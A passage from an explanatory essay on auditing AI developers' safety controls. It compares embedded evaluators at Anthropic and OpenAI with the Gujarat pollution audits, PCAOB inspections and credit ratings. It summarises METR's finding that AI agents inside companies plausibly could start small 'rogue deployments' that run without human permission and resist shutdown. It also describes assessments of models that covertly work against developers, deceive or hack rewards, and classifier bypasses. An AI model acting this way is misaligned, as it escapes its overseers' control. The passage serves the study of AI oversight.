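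This scale is more informative than a pass or fail, but it grades the attack, not the control. It would not cover a Larkfield engineer removing the classifier for a weekend. As under Google DeepMind's framework, a competitor's release could also improve the result even if Larkfield changed nothing. The examiner would still need the accountant's grades for the company's controls as a whole, with the jailbreak's level as one input. Anthropic's draft sensibly borrows a rule from the accountant's approach. The company can raise a jailbreak's level above its calculated score, for instance when the jailbreak makes another unresolved finding worse, but can never lower it.

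## Who examines the controls and what they are allowed to see

Most tests of Larkfield's controls need the company's help. An examiner who can compare the classifier's log with the count of answered requests can discover that one partner's app has skipped the classifier since October. An outsider with an ordinary customer account can see neither record, and could attack the classifier for a month, truthfully report that it withstood the attacks, and never learn about the app.

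Whether anyone finds the gap depends on who looks for it and what Larkfield lets them see. The people looking could be internal auditors, outside auditors who come in for a set task, or embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a developer with close to an employee's access.

### Internal auditors

Larkfield's head of safety signs the release forms. If the company's internal auditors reported to the head of safety, they would have to criticise their own boss, who could then keep the criticism from the directors. Reporting directly to the board avoids this problem. As Gomez and colleagues describe the role, internal auditors also have access to senior management and, in principle, to any information inside the company.

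Schuett was among the first to argue, in 2024, that internal audit could cover organisational risks that tests of a model miss. Schuett also warned that audits may slow down releases, that auditors need rare technical skills, and that independence is hard to keep in a fast-moving company run by its founders. A lack of independence could undo the benefit of having auditors report to the board. If Larkfield's founder picks the directors, for example, an auditor who reports to the board is in practice still reporting to the founder.

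Gomez and colleagues divide the work into model, system and governance levels. The Larkfield examples here are invented, and the ratings are theirs:

| Level | What the auditor might check at Larkfield | How fast the findings go out of date | Cost | Friction with releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether the classifier blocks disguised requests | Fast | High | High |
| System | Whether the logs capture all traffic, and who can copy the weights | Moderately | Medium | Medium |
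| Governance | Whether the release rule can really stop a release, and who can override it | Slowly | Low | Low |

Model-level audits examine the source of the danger most directly, but they need scarce specialists and may be impossible for a model that changes every few days before release. System-level audits test controls in the live business, and ordinary IT and security auditors already have many of the skills needed. Governance audits are not enough on their own, because people in a well-run release meeting can still approve a dangerous model if the test results they are given are wrong. But these audits are cheap, so a company with a small audit budget will be tempted to do little else.

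A combined audit costs the most, but it may catch at one level a fault that is invisible at another. A model-level test of Larkfield's classifier would miss the partner's app, because the classifier works perfectly on the requests it receives. A system-level audit would find the requests that never reach it, and a governance audit could establish who approved the partner's connection.

Technical information such as code and logs gives an auditor much better evidence than policies and organisation charts, but each person given access is someone a thief could bribe or hack. An in-house team keeps the secrets among fewer people, while a fully outsourced one looks more independent. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixed arrangement, in which an internal chief audit executive brings in outside specialists and gives each one only the information the task requires. More frequent audits keep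 the findings current but take up the time of engineers who would otherwise be fixing the problems the last audit found.

None of this helps the public much. Internal auditors may discover more than anyone else, but they report their findings to the developer, which has the least reason to publish them.

### Outside auditors and the four assurance levels

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside auditors use confidential information to verify developers' safety and security claims and judge their practices against relevant standards. They don't think publishing more information could replace these audits, because many of the details are rightly confidential and need an expert to interpret them. They also want auditors to examine the whole company, including its security, its decision-making and the models it uses only internally.

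Audits differ in how much certainty they provide, so the paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | Scope | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasible in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of one system | Largely what the company provides | Much of what the company says | Yes, as the best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | More of the risks across the company | More non-public information | Less of what the company says | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
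| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Deeper again | Few assumptions, but deception is still possible | No |
| AAL-4 | The same full range | Enough to rule out deception that would change the result | Not the company's honesty | No |

At AAL-1, Larkfield might give the auditor the classifier and a description of its use. The auditor could measure the classifier's strength accurately but would miss the partner's app if the description left it out. At AAL-2, the auditor might interview engineers and compare the two request counts, which would reveal the app if Larkfield reported both counts honestly. At AAL-3, the auditor would also check the counts, perhaps by sending marked requests through every partner's app and looking for them in the log.

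AAL-4 requires much more, because the auditor has to assume that Larkfield may be lying. The company could install a stronger classifier only for the audit, or run a second group of servers that keeps no log. A financial auditor who doubts a company's cash balance can check with the bank, but nearly all the evidence about what ran on Larkfield's servers comes from Larkfield itself.

Brundage and colleagues judge that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet achievable, for both technical and organisational reasons. The necessary tools and procedures are immature and would also have to become affordable. They therefore call for a research programme on making AI companies easier to audit, and for early trials at the leading developers. They recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the next step for the companies closest to the state of the art.

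The White House accord doesn't specify an assurance level. An auditor hired by 31 December could work only at AAL-1 and still satisfy the accord, and a customer couldn't tell the resulting opinion from one at AAL-2. The auditor could easily fix this by printing the level beside the opinion.

The paper also suggests letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. For material too sensitive even for that, it suggests having an AI system write a summary. This is weaker because the auditor must trust the AI system, which could leave the partner's app out of a summary of Larkfield's traffic just as a manager could.

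### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly received a model shortly before its release and needed permission to publish what they found. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quotes the company's contracts, which required testers to get written approval before publishing their work. In June 2026, METR (2026) still needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff for its post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

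A few months later, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of the finished model could never have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks come from models that a company uses internally before release. These risks also depend on whether the company's monitors cover all internal use and how staff respond to alerts, which a tester who receives only the model can't examine.

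Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees get office space, company computers and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers.

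Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the embedded evaluators as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. The company withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but says it will generally try to share it when an important question depends on it. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's material.

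Anthropic compares the team to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. Bank examiners have a regulator's legal powers, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it.

Other evaluators get less access than METR, which is in the third of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the first tier. Because access and publication rights differ by tier, readers need to know an evaluator's tier to understand what "independently evaluated" means.

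### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and reported agreements covering four organisations. They are Apollo Research and METR, which had both worked with the company before; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab; and Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works.

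| Assessor | What it examines | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training records and monitoring systems |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Model internals, which it analyses with its own software |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Successive versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
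| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks with a handful of models, the tests themselves, past transcripts and safety case documents |

The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, under which OpenAI may remove even the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls this right to describe the limits of one's own work "meta-transparency".

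Transluce has published its terms in the most detail. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff can ask for more access during the assessment, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It accepts no payment, and OpenAI approves the staff it sends. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report, but Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction is serious if Apollo is right that some of the worst risks arise from those models.

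An unusual rule in Apollo's agreement lets it publish what OpenAI's employees say only if OpenAI formally attests to the statement or Apollo establishes the fact in some other way. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report that it declined. Under this rule, an assessor who heard about the partner's app from a Larkfield engineer over lunch couldn't publish the remark, but could confirm it in the logs. The rule is reasonable, but it works only if assessors can see the logs and have chances to talk informally with staff.

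Assessors are less likely to have an informal lunch with employees at OpenAI than at Anthropic. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected to this restriction and to the assessors' lack of access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

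Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but concludes that they don't meet that promise, and Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. The difference matters most for faults that nobody outside the company suspects. An assessor who must request each document can only request what they already know about, whereas an employee might come across the partner's app in a Slack thread about something else. Publishing a list of refused requests doesn't help with documents that nobody thought to request.

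ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also presents the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House accord. The agreements cover only part of what the accord describes. OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use, so nobody in this group is assigned to check whether the filters on customers' requests ran all autumn. Apollo's work on detection does examine controls, as does a further test of OpenAI's monitors, which METR has agreed in outline. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models, so Goodfire looks more like part of the controls than an examiner of them. Mowshowitz likens its role to contract work.

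### METR's report on four companies

METR had already tried a less intrusive method on several companies at once. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR assessed whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, and keep it going despite attempts to shut it down.

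Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the reasoning they write out before answering, and confidential information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR combined this with its own tests and public sources. It organised the evidence under means (what harm the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity, which is the part that concerns controls (whether an attempt could succeed, given the safeguards).

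METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust. It expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

Before publication, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved which of its non-public information could appear in the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements. But until a company approved its disclosures, it could have left the pilot without public notice. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

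Under these terms, the report supports a general statement about the industry in early 2026, but it doesn't show which of the four companies had the best monitoring, or whether a fifth started the process, disliked its private report and left. METR acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

### What a reader can infer when the evidence is missing

METR's next large assessment had much deeper access to one company. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, using interviews with staff and internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models. This work was separate from the embedded arrangement and had looser redaction rules, which let Anthropic remove any non-public information rather than only a few defined categories.

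METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

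A conclusion without its evidence is still worth something. Take the simpler case of an examiner who reports that Larkfield's classifier is adequate and explains nothing. Let p be the reader's earlier belief that it is adequate, a the chance that the examiner approves an adequate classifier, and b the chance that the examiner approves an inadequate one, which is the audit risk. After a favourable report, the reader should believe that the classifier is adequate with probability:

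p × a ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer's controls are adequate, and the examiner has a 90% chance of approving adequate controls. If the audit risk, meaning the chance that the examiner approves inadequate controls, is 5%, a favorable report raises the reader's estimate to 95%. If the audit risk is 30%, the estimate rises only to 75%. The report is worded identically in both cases, so the reader would normally judge the audit risk from the evidence, such as whether the examiner ran 59 trials or 3,000 and who chose the attacks. Without that evidence, the reader has to guess the audit risk from the examiner's reputation and terms of access.

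The right to block publication makes this worse. If Larkfield secretly commissions three such reviews and blocks the unfavourable ones, an inadequate classifier's chance of getting at least one approval rises from 5% to 14%, assuming the reviewers' mistakes are independent. A reader who sees one favourable review cannot tell that there were two others. A favourable report therefore deserves less weight if the evaluator needed permission to publish it.

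Some of METR's findings about Anthropic depend less on the missing evidence than others. The speed-up rests partly on benchmark results that METR could describe, so readers can question it. On Anthropic's own index, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, and that METR offers two explanations for the difference.

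The cause of the speed-up is harder to check. METR attributed perhaps 80% of it to AI, but with a lot of uncertainty. In informal Slack polls, one piece of evidence that became public, employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because employees gave them with little thought and individual gains don't translate directly into gains for the whole company.

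The forecast calls for the most caution. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it had no confidence in this result, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis. The finding most relevant to future risk was therefore the least stable and the least open to inspection. METR's final view is weak evidence for outsiders, because METR had access to the data and still changed its mind repeatedly.

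Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR's researchers disagreed to some extent. The researchers had seen all the evidence, but readers could not examine it to decide who was right. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that the public must rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

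Readers can also easily count the same evidence twice. Anthropic had earlier published its own estimate of a 1.7-fold acceleration, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer unreleased models. Both estimates draw on Anthropic's internal test scores, so an error in those scores would affect both, and the two do not independently confirm each other.

### The case for withholding evidence

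Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining exactly what drove the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster, worsening the risk that worried METR.

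The argument for withholding that particular evidence is strong. If METR is right that AI research is accelerating, publishing the methods behind it would spread the acceleration to companies with weaker safeguards, and publication couldn't be undone. But the same redactions serve both Anthropic's commercial interest and the public's safety. An outsider can't tell which reason decided a borderline case, and neither would lead the company to publish too much.

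Some secrecy also protects the controls themselves. Larkfield would be foolish to let an examiner publish a jailbreak that still works. Examiners are also targets for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys for using public models in March, and in May probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses. The risk of such attacks is a stronger reason to limit what examiners take away than to limit what they see. An embedded evaluator who works on the company's own computers can read more than a visitor while taking less information away.

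Investors rely on a financial auditor's opinion without reading the working papers, because published standards define what the opinion means and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the auditors. AI has neither safeguard yet, so *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of auditing is premature. Companies don't make standardised claims about loss of control that someone could cleanly verify, and there are no settled methods for measuring that risk. If assessors publish only their judgements, other researchers can't find the mistakes or develop the standards that would make those judgements reliable. On this view, AI assessors should publish more of their evidence than financial auditors do, at least until such standards exist.

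Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to boards, and in some cases regulators, and a redacted one to the public. They also want a body modelled on the PCAOB to oversee the auditors. A regulator or a second evaluator could read the evidence withheld from the public and report whether it supports the conclusion. This would have been especially useful for METR's assessment, because the evidence could be interpreted in several ways and the public had only one group's interpretation.

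A company can also publish measurements of its controls without revealing how to get around them. Larkfield's examiner could leave out the wording of every successful attack and still publish how many attacks the testers tried, who chose them and how many succeeded. Once engineers have closed the route that the partner's app used, the number of October's requests that skipped the classifier is no help to an attacker, but customers could use it to judge how well Larkfield monitors its own controls.

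## Whether auditors report truthfully when the developer pays or grants access

An examiner who discovers that one partner's app has skipped Larkfield's classifier since October has to report it, but has a reason to call the gap a small deficiency when it is really a material weakness. If Larkfield pays the examiner's fee, the examiner may lose next year's contract over a harsh report. An unpaid examiner still needs Larkfield's permission to come back.

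Larkfield can also get a lenient report without any auditor misstating a finding. Suppose five honest firms offer to examine its controls, but one of them never compares the classifier's log with the count of answered requests. Larkfield can ask each firm about its methods and hire the one that skips this check. If someone else chose the firm by lot, Larkfield would have only a one-in-five chance of getting that firm.

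### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on how much these incentives matter comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996 the state required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which the plant chose and paid. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could revoke its certificate for a false report. Even so, auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. This was less than the cost of collecting and analysing the samples, so some auditors probably never took them.

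Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year randomised experiment with the state's regulator. It covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half of them, chosen at random, moved to a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the cost of the measurements.
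- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These colleges could never audit the plants themselves.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings had been closer to these back-checks earned more per audit.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the researchers back-checked a sample of those plants too, without warning the auditors.

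Under the old system, auditors reported that about 85% of readings met the legal limit, but in the back-checks 56% did. The auditors' false readings tended to fall just inside the limit, where a plant passes without looking suspiciously clean. For airborne particles, 73% of their readings were between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the back-checks.

The new system shrank the gap between audits and back-checks from 29 percentage points to about 5. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

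About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system polluted less than those in the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The size of the difference is uncertain because a few plants in the old system had extreme readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped those readings, the estimate dropped to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It seldom threatened to close a plant that was slightly over the limit, but for readings above ten times the limit, it issued a closure warning or cut off the plant's utilities more than 70% of the time.

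The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised that part. They also warn that the back-checkers might collude with auditors over a longer period. Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, and J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* reports that the new rules also require somebody to double-check the auditors' work. The plants pay for these audits, but at a fixed price.

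AI auditing under the White House accord looks a lot like the old system in Gujarat. The developer hires the auditor, the auditor would like to be hired again, and the accord doesn't provide for anyone to repeat the auditor's tests. AI audits are also harder to check in some ways. A second laboratory can measure the same chimney ten days later, but Larkfield may have replaced its classifier by then, and two competent examiners can honestly disagree about a jailbreak. The accord also lacks a regulator that can cut off a company's electricity. But there are few AI evaluators, and each has a reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues think auditors in such concentrated markets have better incentives, though they add that this hasn't been enough to keep American auditors reliable without oversight. The 80% figure may not carry over to AI, but the experiment is strong evidence that the same auditor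 will report differently when somebody other than the audited company chooses, pays and checks them.

### Inspections of company auditors

American companies also pay their own auditors, but the PCAOB inspects the auditors' work. Its inspectors review the files of completed audits for Part I.A deficiencies, which are cases in which the audit firm signed an opinion without obtaining "sufficient appropriate audit evidence" to support it. The company's accounts may still be correct even if the audit was deficient.

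The PCAOB published its latest reports on the six largest firms on 13 August 2026. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the share of inspected audits with such a deficiency:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
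| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

Inspectors pick most audits because they look risky, so these rates probably overstate the problem across all audits. The Center for Audit Quality (2026), an industry body, says that only one of the 312 audits inspected in 2025 was linked to a company correcting its published accounts. Even so, in 2023 about a quarter of the inspected Big Four audits lacked enough evidence to support the auditor's opinion, and investors couldn't have identified those audits by reading the opinions. Smaller firms did worse, and the rate across all inspected firms was 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025).

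The sharp improvement in 2025 may not be entirely real. George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer, calculates in *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that chance alone would produce such a large fall about once in 14,000 times. The earlier trend pointed to a rate of 14% to 17%, about twice the actual 8%. Kramer suspects that the inspectors' superiors became more lenient. The Trump administration's Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had cut the PCAOB's budget and replaced all but one of its board members, and audit firms can privately ask the board or the SEC to remove a finding before publication.

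Kramer admits that this is speculation, and some evidence counts against it. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The Big Four's combined rate was also only 12% in 2020, so a low figure isn't unprecedented. Outsiders can't settle the question, because the law keeps the firms' challenges to draft findings secret.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies are the usual example of what goes wrong when the examined party can shop around. Before the 2008 crash, banks bundled loans together and paid an agency to rate each bundle. Scholl's *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* explains that if one agency wouldn't give a bundle the top rating of AAA, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor, and ratings stopped matching the risks. Government certification of the agencies didn't help much, because the penalties came about a decade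 later and were never large enough to threaten an agency's survival, while an agency that refused to give the ratings banks wanted would have lost business immediately.

Scholl's account is an opinion piece, but Duflo and colleagues cite research consistent with it. One study compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. Another study found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex loan products more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them.

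A developer could shop for an AI examiner in the same way, and the errors would take even longer to surface. Bad mortgages begin to default within a few years, but a serious vulnerability in a classifier may go unexploited until somebody tries to build a weapon.

### How AI evaluators are funded

The best-known AI evaluators have avoided taking fees from developers. METR gets most of its income from donations and a small part from a contract with the European AI Office. It has not accepted money from AI companies, and it turns down donations from employees of frontier developers. However, it makes significant use of free access to the companies' models, for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its embedded assessment, and the UK's AISI is a government body.

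An evaluator funded by donations doesn't need to charge developers, but it faces other constraints. Barnes, who founded METR, notes that it must compete with developers for staff because the companies' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they train their models. Such an evaluator also has to raise money before it can take on more work, so donations may not cover regular audits of every large developer.

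METR still depends on Anthropic and OpenAI for access, and either could decline to renew it. Its published criticisms show that an evaluator can speak up despite this risk, but outsiders can't tell when an evaluator has softened a criticism.

Working inside a company may also make an examiner more sympathetic to it. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who reports having audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that auditors who get a desk and go to staff drinks on Fridays find it harder to criticise people who have almost become friends. But Chiodo also thinks that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are no more use to them than none. Both points are plausible, and together they mean that contact with staff helps an examiner find faults but also makes it harder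 to report them. The Gujarat experiment offers little guidance here, since those auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant. Rotating the individual assessors every year or two might help, but some of what they had learned would be lost.

The auditors that the accord's signatories must hire by 31 December may have much closer financial ties to them. In *Schellman CEO*, an article for Fortune, Desai (2026) objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could both keep the promise with assessments of very different rigour, and one could hire the firm that helped design its controls. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain business from stricter rules on qualifications, but her description of the accord is accurate.

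Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start. This would help readers interpret a report, but the Gujarat audits suggest that it would do little to change what the report contains. Everyone there knew that the plants paid the auditors. The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable, but the false readings continued.

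### The dismissals at OpenAI

Examiners also rely on what they are told by employees, whose jobs depend on the company. In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

The two sides disagree about the reason for the dismissals. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says the reason given, only verbally and without details, was how Korbak had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. Korbak believes the true reason was months of warnings that the company was losing its ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni says the reason given was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Balesni took this as an accusation of leaking the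 company's intellectual property, and denies doing so. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the three wrote in a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. They feared that communications about the dismissals had made their former colleagues less willing to disagree openly.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company also referred to a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter", but did not describe it. It denied firing the researchers for raising safety concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for doing so.

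The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A developer needs rules about secrets, and OpenAI may have had a good reason for the dismissals that it cannot fairly publish, since employers often keep such matters private. Korbak also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, but in November the company named METR as one of its four embedded assessors. Whoever is right, an engineer still at OpenAI who knows that three colleagues lost their jobs after dealing with outside safety groups, but doesn't know which rule they broke, has a good reason to say less to the next assessor.

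Changing who pays the examiner wouldn't solve this problem. Larkfield could reduce it by writing down what staff may tell an examiner and promising not to discipline anyone for answering an examiner's questions honestly. If Larkfield accused an engineer of leaking secrets to the examiner, someone outside the company could review the evidence in confidence.

### Separating the choice of examiner from the fee

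One proposed remedy is to pay examiners from a common pool or from public money. The Gujarat experiment paid auditors from a pool, but the researchers doubt that higher pay would have achieved much without the back-checks, because an auditor could have kept the extra money without reporting any more truthfully. If Larkfield and its competitors paid into a fund but each still picked its own examiner, a lenient examiner would still attract more clients. With public money, a government that wants faster AI development can shrink an examiner's budget, a risk that the cuts at the PCAOB illustrate.

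Having a third party assign the examiner directly addresses shopping for examiners, but it is harder to arrange for AI than for textile plants. Few people have the skills, and Larkfield would reasonably object to giving its secrets to an examiner who also works for a competitor. Learning a developer's systems may take months, so drawing a new examiner every year would waste much of that work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complicated clients. An outside body could draw an examiner from an approved list to serve Larkfield for three years, and let Larkfield reject a name only for a documented conflict of interest or security risk.

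Back-checks on AI examiners would have to be more frequent than those on auditors in Gujarat. An auditor there who falsified one reading at each of ten plants, with a 20% chance of a back-check on each reading, faced an 89% chance that a back-checker would repeat at least one false reading. An AI examiner may have only one client, so at the same rate there would be an 80% chance that nobody checked its work that year. Because there are so few large developers, a second team could repeat part of every examination.

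### An overseer for the examiners

Brundage and colleagues propose a body to oversee AI auditors, modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB's record partly supports the idea. Its inspectors find weak audits that investors would otherwise never hear about, and the deficiency rates it publishes let the public compare audit firms. A similar body for AI would first need shared standards of evidence, which AI auditing still lacks.

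The same record shows how an overseer can weaken. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that the PCAOB brought 37 disciplinary actions against auditors in 2025, down from 51, and that its fines fell by half to about $17.6 million. Kramer also notes that the PCAOB's chair, the chair's chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work at EY, the firm whose rate fell furthest among the Big Four. There is no evidence that any of them intervened, and Kramer asks only for confirmation that they stayed out of decisions about EY. An overseer of AI evaluators would face this potential conflict of interest from the start, because many of the people qualified for the job will have worked for a developer or an evaluator.

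An AI overseer could avoid some of the doubt about the 2025 results by publishing how many draft findings its board removed, at whose request and why. It could do this without naming the company or revealing how to defeat a control.

### A market in licensed verifiers

Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, wants private firms to verify developers' safety. As Scholl describes the plan, the government would set safety standards in terms of outcomes and license independent verification organisations to check whether developers meet them. Developers that took part voluntarily would get some protection from lawsuits. Verifiers would compete to find better ways of measuring safety, and could lose their licences if the developers they certified missed the standards. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that the plan would "insulate the facts" from political decisions about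 what to do with them.

Scholl replies that verifiers would compete to be quick and cheap. Someone buying a building wants strict fire codes because they don't want it to burn down. But a company buying AI would suffer only part of the harm from a catastrophe, so it may accept a verifier that does the minimum. Assigning verifiers at random would stop developers from shopping around, but Scholl thinks it would also remove the competition that is supposed to drive innovation.

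Gujarat supports Scholl's first point, since competition there pushed the price of an audit below the cost of doing one. The second point seems too pessimistic. Gujarat's auditors had no say in which plants they audited, but in the second year they earned more for accuracy. An outside body could likewise assign verifiers and still have them compete on accuracy, by giving more work to those whose findings held up under back-checks.

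The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would require the largest developers to retain a licensed verifier. The requirement would apply to those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years. The verifier would assess whether the developer's safety framework and controls are adequate, with a report at least every six months. A wider group of developers would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own frameworks.

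Several of the bill's provisions address the incentive problem:

- The verifier sends each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, which makes it harder for the developer to bury a bad one.
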